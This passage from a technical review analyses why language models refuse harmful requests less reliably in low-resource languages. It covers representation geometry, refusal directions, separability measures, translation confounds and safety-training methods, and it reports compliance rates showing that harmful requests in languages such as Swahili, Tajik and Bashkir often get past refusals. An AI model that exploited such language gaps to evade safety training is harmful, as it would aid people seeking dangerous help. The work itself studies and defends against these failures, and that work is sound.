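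The example probably exaggerates the problem for tests made up of harmful and harmless requests, where harmfulness may cause much of the variation. It is more realistic for scores based on ordinary sentences, which hardly vary in harmfulness.

### Shared meaning in the middle layers

The premise that translations occupy corresponding places is well supported, but mainly for the middle layers. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar hidden states there. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared each sentence's five nearest neighbours in English with the nearest neighbours of its translation. In two models with eight billion parameters, the overlap was highest in the middle layers for Italian, Dutch, Japanese and Korean. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found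 the same pattern in a small model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, so the pattern does not require English to dominate the training text.

All of these languages have plenty of text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* also compared its English model with separate models for four low-resource languages, Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic. In the middle layer, CKA was between 0.80 and 0.84 for true translations and between 0.24 and 0.41 for mismatched sentences. The languages themselves therefore don't seem to prevent the spaces from having similar shapes. But each model had learned from a relatively large amount of text in its own language, and CKA can be high even when one space is rotated relative to the other, a rotation that a multilingual model would not undo.

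In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) challenge the idea that middle layers are independent of language. They gave Llama 3.2 1B the same parliamentary sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the sentences were closer to their own language's average than to either of the other two averages. A classifier could also identify about 200 languages from the hidden states at every layer, with F1 scores (which combine missed and false identifications) of 0.88 to 0.91 out of 1.

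These results are compatible with shared meaning if each language's embeddings are shifted by a constant offset. Suppose every sentence lies 10 from its language's average, and two languages' averages are 1 apart, with this offset at right angles to differences in meaning. Each sentence is then 10 from its own language's average and about 10.05 from the other's, so all count as grouped by language. Yet each sentence is 1 away from its translation and usually much further from other sentences in its own language. Martins and Dunn's test establishes that language remains identifiable, but not that it matters more than meaning. They acknowledge that the middle layers may contain shared concepts. Their model is small, and larger ones may keep less information about language in their middle layers.

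### Safety training at the layer of shared meaning

If translations have similar representations in the middle layers, safety training based on those layers should extend to languages it did not cover. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a three-stage method.

They first find the layer where meaning most outweighs language. They give a model the same requests in several languages and group the hidden states at each layer in two ways, by language and by request. For each hidden state they compute its silhouette value,

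(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. If a request lies 2 from its translations on average and 5 from the nearest other request and its translations, the value is (5 − 2) / 5 = 0.6. Averaging these values gives one score for the grouping by request and another for the grouping by language. The chosen layer is the one where the first score exceeds the second by the most, which the researchers call the semantic bottleneck. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it is layer 14 of 32. In six Qwen models it lies between 45% and 68% of the way through the layers.

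In the second stage, the researchers freeze the model and train a small network, the interpreter, to classify hidden states at this layer as harmful or harmless. In the third, they train the model to take this classification into account. If the interpreter classifies the hidden states as harmful, the system inserts a short text before the reply, stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse it in the user's language. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

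All the training examples were in English, Chinese or Korean. The tests covered these and seven other languages, using Deng and colleagues' harmful requests and a translated version of the HarmBench benchmark. The table gives the average harmful compliance rate on the two test sets, including the rate for the best ordinary training method for each model, which was either KTO or ORPO. Both methods teach a model to prefer good answers to bad ones.

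| Model | Training | Ten languages | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 24.7% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KTO | 4.4% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LASA | 2.8% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 18.8% | 71.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORPO | 7.0% | 50.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LASA | 4.1% | 19.0% | 10.5% |

Ordinary training in the same three languages already reached 4.4%, so most of the fall from 24.7% to 2.8% does not depend on the bottleneck. LASA's clearest advantage is in Swahili, especially for Qwen. But GPT-4o graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders on only 80% of a small Swahili sample, compared with at least 95% in every other language.

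The best evidence that the layer matters comes from training the interpreter on different layers. When Yang and colleagues trained it on Llama's final layer, the average compliance rate was 8.0%, worse than with KTO alone. Performance also got worse towards the first layers. A classifier that learned harmfulness from three languages thus seems to work in others mainly at layers where translations lie close together. This supports the premise that translations occupy corresponding places, and to some extent the premise that harmful requests are separate from harmless ones in both languages.

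The interpreter also depends on how well the model knows the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the interpreter's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a Swahili knowledge test and then levelled off. The fitted curve explains 98.8% of the variation, but it has three adjustable constants and the paper lists only six Qwen2.5 models. If the relationship is real, an ordinary knowledge test might be enough to predict where the interpreter works, with no need for geometry.

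LASA provides no evidence about the other two premises because it does not depend on them. The interpreter learns its own boundary between harmful and harmless requests, which need not follow the model's refusal direction. The method then inserts an instruction to refuse, whatever the request's harmfulness score. It could therefore succeed even if the refusal direction differed in every language or every score were below the threshold.

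The untrained Llama model shows that representing meaning similarly across languages is not enough to make a model refuse consistently across them. It already had the bottleneck, yet it complied with 42.5% of harmful requests in Korean and only 10.5% in Javanese, which has far less text. Even with LASA, Swahili and Bengali remained the worst languages in both models. Either the interpreter failed to detect the harm in the requests that the model answered, or the model received the instruction to refuse and answered anyway. The interpreter's verdicts on those requests would show which happened, but the compliance rates cannot.

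## How well harmful and harmless requests are separated in each language

A model can refuse selectively in Swahili only if its hidden states for harmful Swahili requests differ from those for harmless ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) reports that models often fail to separate the two outside English, and that this weakens their refusals. Later studies measured the separation language by language, but with different measures and different kinds of harmless text, and both choices affect the results considerably.

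### Measures of separability

The simplest measure is the distance between class means, ‖μ_H − μ_N‖, where μ_H is the average hidden state of the harmful requests and μ_N is the average for the harmless ones. This distance doesn't depend on how widely the requests scatter around those averages.

The silhouette score accounts for the scatter within each group. *LASA* used this score to find its layer. Here the two groups are harmful and harmless requests, so a is a request's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, a score near 0 means they overlap, and a negative score means requests tend to lie closer to the other group than to their own.

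The Bhattacharyya distance measures how much two distributions p and q overlap:

D = −ln ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

D is 0 for identical distributions and grows as the overlap shrinks. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation, D is 0.5 when their averages are two standard deviations apart.

A spatial margin is the distance between harmful requests and the region that harmless requests occupy. The margin gap is the difference between the margin in English and in another language.

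A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores each request with a weighted sum of the entries in its hidden state, using weights learned from labelled examples. Its accuracy is the share of requests whose scores fall on the correct side of a cut-off. Its AUC, which needs no cut-off, is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because hidden states have so many entries, a probe can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly by luck, so only its results on requests outside the training set are informative.

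These measures can disagree. Suppose that the first entry of a hidden state depends on the subject of a request and the second on its harmfulness, and that three languages have the following hidden states:

| Language | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Distance between means | Silhouette score | AUC of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, −1) | 2 | 0.17 | 1 |
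| B | (5, 1), (−5, 1) | (5, −1), (−5, −1) | 2 | −0.39 | 1 |
| C | (0, 3), (0, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −3) | 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

In language B, each harmful request is 10 away from the other harmful request but only 2 away from the harmless request on the same subject. This gives a = 10, b = 6.1 and a silhouette score of (6.1 − 10) / 10 = −0.39, the lowest of the three languages. But a probe that uses only the second entry classifies every request in B correctly, while no linear probe can classify every request in C correctly. The distance between the harmful and harmless means is the same in all three languages.

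A model that bases its refusals on the second entry would work perfectly in B, so a low silhouette score may reflect only how varied the requests are. A high AUC can overstate how well refusals will work if the probe relies on a direction other than the refusal direction.

### Before and after preference tuning

Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, examined how preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer, changes the separation between harmful and harmless requests. They studied seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They could compare six of the tuned models with their base models, but the seventh, Phi-4, had no public base model.

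For each of four languages, the researchers extracted the final-layer hidden states for 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic sentences. They kept the ten directions along which the states varied most. The table gives the silhouette scores before and after tuning.

| Model | English | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.01 → 0.54 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.09 |
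| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.13 → 0.32 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.03 → 0.32 | 0.04 → 0.12 | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Llama-Guard-3 8B | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.17 | 0.23 → 0.15 | 0.00 → 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.03 → 0.10 | 0.21 → 0.09 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.08 → 0.39 | 0.04 → 0.13 | 0.24 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| Phi-4 14B | tuned only: 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

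In English, the average silhouette score over the six pairs rose from 0.06 to 0.35. It rose from 0.04 to 0.15 in German and from almost zero to 0.04 in Chinese. In Hindi the average hardly changed, and the score fell in four of the six models, though only slightly in Llama-3.1. The Bhattacharyya distance for Hindi also fell in those four models. For German in Qwen-2.5, the Bhattacharyya distance fell slightly while the silhouette score rose.

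Verma and Bharadwaj also tried a harder comparison, in which each harmless sentence was a toxic one with a word or two changed. In Llama-2, the toxic and harmless sentences still separated in English after tuning, but in Hindi they showed no clear separation before or after tuning.

These results are good evidence that tuning increases the separation most in English. They provide little evidence about low-resource languages, because the study included none. Verma and Bharadwaj call the three languages other than English medium-resource, but German and Chinese are high-resource by the Common Crawl measure. The separation also doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language. Hindi has much less text online than Chinese, yet it scored higher in every tuned model, including Qwen-2.5, which comes from a Chinese company.

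The scores are also hard to compare between languages. Before tuning, Hindi was better separated than English in five of the six models, probably not because the models understood Hindi better. Each language had its own set of sentences, so the toxic Hindi sentences may have differed from the other Hindi sentences in length or source as well as in toxicity. Changes within a language are more reliable, although they include the effects of all the training between the base and released models. The test sentences were toxic remarks rather than requests, and the study did not measure how often the models refused.

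### Silhouette scores and compliance

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) measured both separation and refusal. The researchers took 385 harmful English requests and had GPT-5.4 write a harmless counterpart to each by replacing only the harmful phrase. For example, a request for a letter "inciting violence or harm towards" a group became one "encouraging peace and support toward" it. Reviewers checked that the structure and length stayed the same, so a silhouette score could not be high just because harmful requests were longer. The researchers then translated the requests into 17 other languages with Google Translate and sorted those languages into four resource tiers.

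They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. Before computing silhouette scores, they kept only the directions that probes had shown to be useful for detecting harm. This removes much of the variation in subject that lowered language B's score in the example.

In all three models, the silhouette scores were high and stable in the top two resource tiers and declined from the third tier on. Guaraní had the lowest scores, near or below zero at every layer. Swahili scored well below the other languages in its tier (Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi), and its compliance was unusually high, at 96% in Qwen and 95% in Aya. Swahili's silhouette scores therefore indicated a failure that its resource tier would not have.

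The separation scores predicted compliance less well when comparing models. Aya's separation fell the most from the top tier to the bottom, but its average compliance in the bottom tier was about 35%, compared with 55% for Qwen and nearly 80% for Llama. The paper also says Aya complied in 95% of bottom-tier conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the 35% figure. Separation was also less informative when measured with probes, which still had a high AUC in the third tier, where refusals were already failing.

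*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, by Anastasiia Ivanova, gives exact figures for five languages in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table uses Joshi and colleagues' classes, in which class 5 languages have the most resources.

| Language | Resource class | Silhouette score | 95% interval | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.356 | 0.345–0.377 | 4.9% |
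| Belarusian | 3 | 0.169 | 0.155–0.195 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 0.085 | not given | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 1 | 0.065 | 0.061–0.082 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 0.046 | 0.045–0.061 | 87.9% |

Compliance rises as separation falls, except between the last two languages. Harmful and harmless requests are slightly better separated in Tajik than in Bashkir, but the model complied with more requests in Tajik. The correlation between separation and compliance is −0.91. With only five languages, Fisher's method gives a 95% interval from −0.99 to −0.16, so the true relationship could be anything from very strong to weak.

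The resource classes put the languages in the same order, so a tester could have ranked the languages in this sample just as well without examining the model. The classes would also have predicted roughly equal compliance in Tajik and Bashkir. The number of speakers would have been a worse guide, since Yoruba has about nine times as many native speakers as Belarusian.

All the silhouette scores also come from a single layer, chosen because it worked for English. Ivanova found signs that the relevant signal for Bashkir and Tajik lies in other layers, so the low scores for these two languages may partly reflect the choice of layer.

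The compliance rates also need some caution, because both Ivanova and Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply that was not a refusal as compliance. For Belarusian, a stricter count of successful attacks gave 16%, compared with 24.7% in the table. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of harmful requests for African languages, has a separate category for deflections, in which the model misunderstands the request or answers off-topic. Switching from English to an African language mainly increased deflections and did not consistently increase harmful answers. Ifebi and colleagues did exclude incoherent replies, but a fluent answer to a misunderstood question would pass their filter. Some of the compliance that low separation predicts may therefore be misunderstanding rather than harmful help.

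### Training a model to widen the margin

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that harmful requests lay closer to the region of harmless ones in low-resource languages than in English. This gap in margin was strongly correlated with compliance with harmful requests. A correlation cannot establish that poor separation causes compliance, but the researchers then used the separation to train models, which comes closer to establishing it.

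Their training method, Multilingual Spatial Margin Gap-based Optimization (SMO), uses English as the standard. For each training example, it adjusts the model based on the margin gap between English and the target language, while trying to preserve the model's performance in English. The researchers applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Compliance in low-resource languages fell to nearly zero, and often exactly zero, while the models' general multilingual abilities remained strong.

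The same models refused reliably after further training, so a shortage of text in the first stage of training does not make these failures inevitable. We would also expect this result if poor separation caused the failures. But SMO adjusts a model's weights, which can change much more than the margin. The training may have taught the models to refuse in Swahili by some other route, with the wider margin as a side effect. Moving harmful Swahili requests away from harmless ones could also raise the harmful requests' scores above the refusal threshold. The models might then refuse more even if the original separation had been good enough.

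Other methods achieve similar results without using the margin. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on safety examples generated from templates in many languages. Average compliance with Deng and colleagues' harmful requests fell to between 0.5% and 2.7% outside English, and to between 0.7% and 2.3% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The improvement extended to 16 languages not used in training.

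*MPO* (2025) uses another internal signal, the reward gap, which is how much more strongly a model favours a safe answer than an unsafe one. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a Llama model trained this way, it complied with 3.9% of non-English requests. *MPO* reports that safe and unsafe answers in Swahili became easier to tell apart in the model's hidden states. Clearer separation may therefore accompany many kinds of successful safety training, whether or not it is why the training works.

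A stricter test of SMO would train two copies of a model on the same examples, one with the real margin gaps and one with the gaps shuffled among the examples. If only the first copy learned to refuse in Swahili, the margin signal would have to be responsible. Even if the margin gap does not cause compliance, it can serve as an early warning as long as it predicts compliance in languages and models outside the original sample.

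### Translation errors as a rival explanation

Most of these measurements use machine-translated requests, and a bad translation can make separation look poor and compliance look high. If the translation of "How do I kill a person?" reads like a question about ending a computer process, its hidden state will lie among those of harmless requests. The model will be right to answer it, but the study will count the answer as harmful compliance. Low-resource languages tend to have the worst machine translation, so translation errors alone could produce correlations among separation, compliance and resources.

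Translation affects the results. Ifebi and colleagues also translated their requests into each language, back into English and then into the language again. This raised Aya's compliance in Korean from 14% to 51% and Llama's in Hindi from 15% to 48%. Each comparison used the same language and model, so the repeated translation must be responsible. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that it produces more natural phrasing, which makes harm harder to detect. Compliance could also rise if translation removed some of the harmful content. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), which translated two English test sets into five Indian languages, reports that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear.

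*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* tests this explanation most directly. Balani and Panda trained probes on English hidden states and applied them to nine other languages. They used an easy set, in which the harmless requests were ordinary instructions unrelated to the harmful ones, and a hard set, in which the harmless requests were worded like harmful ones. To check the translations, they translated the hard set back into English and compared it with the original using chrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short strings of characters two texts share. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B.

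| Language | chrF | AUC, easy set | AUC, hard set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| Mandarin | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 |

Harmful and harmless requests look almost perfectly separated on the easy set, even in Amharic. But the AUC for Amharic is close to chance on the hard set, so testing with only the easy set would have missed the problem.

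Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese have nearly the same chrF, but the drop in AUC for Telugu is five to ten times as large as for the other two. Swahili and Mandarin also have similar chrF but different drops. Across all nine languages, a lower resource tier was still associated with a larger drop after controlling for chrF, with a partial correlation of 0.70 in Qwen and 0.71 in Aya. Also controlling for tokens per word reduced the correlations to 0.28 and 0.42, and they were no longer significant. Nine languages are too few to separate these influences.

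But chrF is a poor measure of the errors that matter here. In the hard set, a single word can determine whether a request is harmful, and mistranslating that word barely changes the score. Translating back with the same program can also hide an error, because the program may turn its wrong word back into the right English one. Matching chrF scores therefore don't guarantee that the translations preserved the harmfulness of the requests equally well.

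One can estimate how common such errors would have to be. Suppose that a probe is otherwise perfect, that translation makes a share e of the harmful requests harmless, and that it makes a share f of the harmless requests harmful. The probe's AUC is then

AUC = 1 − (e + f) / 2

For translation errors alone to explain the Telugu AUC of 0.791, e + f would have to be about 0.42, for example 21% of each group. The Amharic figure would require 44% of each. That seems too many for errors to be the whole explanation for Amharic, because its chrF of 55.5 indicates translations that are poor but still related to the originals. Errors are harder to rule out as the whole explanation for Telugu, because the requests differ by design in only a few decisive words and the translation program was small.

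A better check is whether the translated requests kept their meaning. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), two language models judged whether each translation kept the original action, target, constraints and details. Depending on the language and the judge, 86.5% to 100% of requests passed. If 13.5% of harmful requests became harmless in translation and the model answered all of them, this would add at most 13.5 percentage points to the compliance rate. Errors at that rate would explain little of the 92% compliance in Tajik or the 88% in Bashkir, although those results came from a different translation program and most likely different languages.

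Ivanova reviewed her translations by hand using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, as she is not fluent in the three languages she added. She is least confident in the Bashkir versions. Bashkir also has the lowest silhouette score, so translation errors might explain why it scores below Tajik.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations of harmful English requests with versions adapted to the local culture. In the model's hidden states, the two versions closely resembled each other, but both were only weakly connected to the English requests. This counts against clumsy translation as the main cause of the weak connection, because the adapted versions should then have been closer to the English requests than the literal ones were. However, the adapted versions also differ from the English requests in content, which could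 have weakened their connection too.

GPT-4 complied with Deng and colleagues' harmful requests more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, even though native speakers had translated them, so machine translation can't explain the whole gap in behaviour. Measuring separability on those requests and on harmless ones translated just as carefully would show how much of the poor separation comes from the model rather than the translations.

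## Whether languages share one refusal direction

Refusals learned in English can carry over to Swahili only if the direction from harmless to harmful requests is much the same in both languages. Researchers find that languages share this direction when a model already refuses most harmful requests in them. When the model rarely refuses in a language, they usually find that its direction matches the others weakly or not at all, but part of that result comes from how they chose their requests.

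### A difference of two averages

The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For a language ℓ, the direction at a given layer and position is again the average hidden state of the harmful requests minus that of the harmless ones:

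r_ℓ = μ_H − μ_N

Suppose harmful requests average (3, 1) in English and harmless ones average (1, 1), so r is (2, 0). If the averages in another language are (2, 5) and (1, 4), its r is (1, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 0.71, or an angle of 45 degrees. The second language's hidden states lie in a different part of the space, but subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one removes that offset.

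A cosine near zero means the directions are unrelated. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size have a cosine within 0.03 of zero about 95% of the time. Real hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so chance cosines are probably somewhat further from zero.

Each layer gives a different direction, and researchers usually keep the one with the most effect on refusal. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten high-resource languages and scaled each direction to length 1. They found the strongest effect at layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B.

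### Near-parallel directions in most of 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the first broad comparison. They took harmful requests from three English test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and translated both into 13 languages with Google Translate. They computed each language's refusal direction from up to 128 requests of each kind.

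The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. Their similarity peaked around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and between layers 19 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B. Wang et al. and Ivanova also tested the effect of adding or removing directions. Directions from languages with reliable refusals changed refusal in other languages too, but directions from languages with very weak refusals had little consistent effect.

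Yoruba was the exception. Llama complied with 83% of harmful Yoruba requests, Qwen2.5-7B with 74% and Gemma with 57%. But Llama also complied with 29% of harmful requests in Korean and 25% in Japanese, compared with 2% in English, although the Korean and Japanese refusal directions were similar to the English one. A model can therefore fail to refuse a substantial share of harmful requests even in a language with a similar refusal direction. A tester who looked only at the cosine similarity would miss the difference in compliance between Korean and Spanish.

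The way the researchers selected requests also limits what the cosines can show. They computed a refusal score from the probability P that the model's first token is one that typically opens a refusal:

refusal score = log( P / (1 − P) )

The score is positive when the model is more likely to open with a refusal than without one. In each language, the analysis excludes harmful requests with negative scores. This ties the direction to refusal but also leaves out the requests for which safety behaviour did not transfer. The cosines therefore mainly show that when a model is inclined to refuse in two languages, its refusal directions in those languages are similar.

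The few Yoruba requests that pass this filter may be unusual. Llama's typical refusal of a Yoruba request begins with the English word "I", so its Yoruba direction may partly reflect whatever makes the model reply in English. The model may also decline some requests because it does not understand them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that the directions for safety refusals are more similar to one another than to the directions for refusals due to inability or an unclear question. An average over Yoruba refusals could mix safety refusals with refusals caused by not understanding the request. Poor separation is a less likely explanation in Llama, where Yoruba had a higher silhouette score than German.

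### Angles in a matched set of requests

Ifebi and colleagues found less agreement between languages when they used matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They trained probes to detect harm in each language and measured the angle between the English probes' directions and those of each other language's probes. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees for high-resource languages (cosines of 0.77 to 0.42) and about 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource languages.

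These angles probably overstate the differences between languages. With only 385 pairs and thousands of entries in each hidden state, many sets of weights classify the training requests equally well. Even two probes trained on separate halves of the English requests might point in very different directions, so the angle between them would be a useful baseline. The difference of means is more stable because it is calculated without searching for the best weights.

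The same researchers also looked for more than one shared direction. Starting from the English refusal direction, they fitted five directions at right angles to one another, favouring those that also separated harmful from harmless requests in other languages. Only the first direction separated them. The average gap between harmful and harmless requests along it was 9.7 in English and 5.3 in the other languages for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.1 and 3.8 for Aya-Expanse-8B, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B. Along the other four directions, the gaps outside English were close to zero or reversed. Even the first direction barely separated harmful from harmless requests in Swahili and the lowest-resource languages.

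### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so it was unclear whether other low-resource languages would behave the same way. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B. At layer 30, the best layer for English, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English direction, and the Tajik and Yoruba directions also diverged from it.

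This matches the model's compliance rates, which were moderate in Belarusian and much higher in the other three languages. Like Korean and Japanese in Llama, Belarusian has a refusal direction close to the English one and a moderate failure rate. In these few cases, languages with a very low cosine had very high compliance rates, but a high cosine did not guarantee reliable refusals.

Similarity to English varies by layer. Bashkir's peaks at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's peaks, more weakly, at layers 20 to 25. This could mean that the signal appears too late in Bashkir for the layers that would normally act on it, and fades too early in Tajik. However, the search covered 240 cosines (48 layers at five positions each), and the largest would be above average even if there were no real match. Ivanova gives confidence intervals for the compliance rates and silhouette scores but not for the cosines.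 All the results come from one model, so the shifts may not occur in others.

Another possible explanation for the low cosine is that the Bashkir direction is noisy, because the model refuses so few Bashkir requests. The dataset has 260 harmful training requests per language. If the filter agreed with the model's final answers, about 31 would remain in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik. The expected cosine between an estimated direction and the true one is roughly

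1 / √(1 + (S² / ‖r‖²)(1/n_H + 1/n_N))

where n_H and n_N are the numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and S² is the average squared distance of a request from its group's mean. Two requests from the same group are about √(2S²) apart, and two from different groups about √(2S² + ‖r‖²), so S² can be estimated from the silhouette score. Bashkir's score of 0.046 implies that S² is about five times ‖r‖². With 31 harmful and 128 harmless requests, the expected cosine is then about 0.91, and even with only five harmful requests it would be about 0.70.

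Random error alone is therefore unlikely to turn a perfect match into −0.01. Either the model represents harm differently in Bashkir at this layer, or the few requests it refuses in Bashkir differ from those it refuses in English. Translation errors could contribute to both.

### The retained component in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong and colleagues compared English with Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Besides the cosine, they report a retained component, the share of the English direction that remains in the other language:

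retained component = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en) = cos(r_en, r_ℓ) × ‖r_ℓ‖ / ‖r_en‖

The table gives the cosine and the retained component at layer 16 for literal translations that native speakers had corrected.

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.07 / 2.1% | −0.15 / −7.4% | −0.04 / −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.02 / −0.6% | −0.03 / −1.6% | 0.03 / 1.0% |
| Swahili | −0.15 / −7.4% | 0.46 / 27.3% | −0.02 / −1.1% |
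| Twi | 0.08 / 3.7% | 0.12 / 5.8% | 0.14 / 8.6% |

In 11 of the 12 pairings, less than 10% of the English direction remains, and in six of those the retained component is negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where about 27% remains ((r_en · r_sw) / (r_en · r_en) = 4.73 / 17.32).

The 27% figure depends on both angle and length. The cosine is 0.46, so the Swahili difference is 0.273 / 0.463, or 59%, as long as the English one. A Swahili difference parallel to the English one but only 27% as long would give the same figure, and the model would then have the same signal in a weaker form. So would a difference of equal length with a cosine of 0.27, but the signal would then be mostly different. Dividing the retained component by the cosine for the other 11 pairings gives lengths between 28% and 60% of the English one. Swahili in Llama therefore stands out for its angle, since its length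 is within the range of the others.

The retained component also can't show whether requests reach the refusal threshold, because it is calculated from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which leaves out the language's offset. In Llama, harmful Swahili requests had negative projections onto the English refusal direction, even though the Swahili difference agreed fairly well with the English one.

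The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Native speakers judged Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili, which fits the geometry. But Oppong and colleagues also computed the probability that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal phrase. Averaged over the models, this was 3.6% in Hausa and 0.2% in Swahili, even though Hausa retained almost none of the English refusal direction in any model. The measure favours short phrases, so differences between languages may partly reflect how their refusal phrases are worded.

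### How harmless requests change the result

The harmful requests in this study were translations of one English set, but the harmless ones came from different sources: a dataset of safety prompts for English, a collection of English–Twi sentence pairs for Twi, and versions of Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions, for the other languages. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages therefore also reflects differences in subject, length and form, which vary by language.

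Such a mismatch can make a direction that transfers perfectly appear not to transfer. Suppose harm shifts the hidden state by (1, 0) in both English and Swahili, but the Swahili harmless texts are offset by (0.9, 3) from where translations of the English ones would be. The measured Swahili direction is then (1, 0) − (0.9, 3) = (0.1, −3). Its cosine with the English direction is 0.03 and its retained component is 10%, similar to the figures in the table.

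Results from Aziz and colleagues suggest this may have happened. The retained component was negative for Amharic in both Llama and Qwen, meaning that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Amharic requests tended to score higher than harmless ones in the same two models, using a direction pooled from several languages and harmless requests translated from a single English set. The layers differed considerably in Llama (10 and 16) but hardly at all in Qwen (15 and 16), so layer choice probably doesn't explain the disagreement in Qwen. The harmless requests are a more likely cause.

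Using translations of the same prompts in every language, as Wang and colleagues did, can make refusal directions look too similar. If the harmful set contains more requests to write a tutorial and the harmless set more general questions, this difference carries over into every language and raises the similarity. Suppose the first entry of r represents harm as English represents it, the second the kind of request, and the third harm as the other language represents it. If r is (1, 2, 0) for English and (0, 2, 1) for the other language, the cosine is 0.8, even though the parts that concern harm are at right angles. These directions affect refusal across languages, so the kind of request is unlikely to explain all of the similarity, but it may have raised the cosines.

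Computing two directions from the same harmless texts can also inflate the cosine between them. Oppong and colleagues report cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 between the directions for literal and culturally adapted requests, both measured from the same harmless average. If that average lies at (0, 0), the literal requests at (5, 0.5) and the adapted ones at (5, −0.5), the cosine is 0.98, largely because both groups are far from the harmless texts. Unrelated questions in the same style might score almost as high. The reported cosines are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a model represents the two versions alike. Using a separate harmless set for each version would be a fairer test.

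### Training translations to point the same way

These comparisons are correlational. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, instead changed the geometry and measured how safety changed. For each training request, they take the hidden state of the last token in each language, pass it through a learned linear map and scale the result to length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The vectors are collinear, meaning that they all lie on one line through the origin, exactly when every singular value except σ₁ is zero. The multilingual consistency loss, which training tries to make small, is

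L = −log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) )

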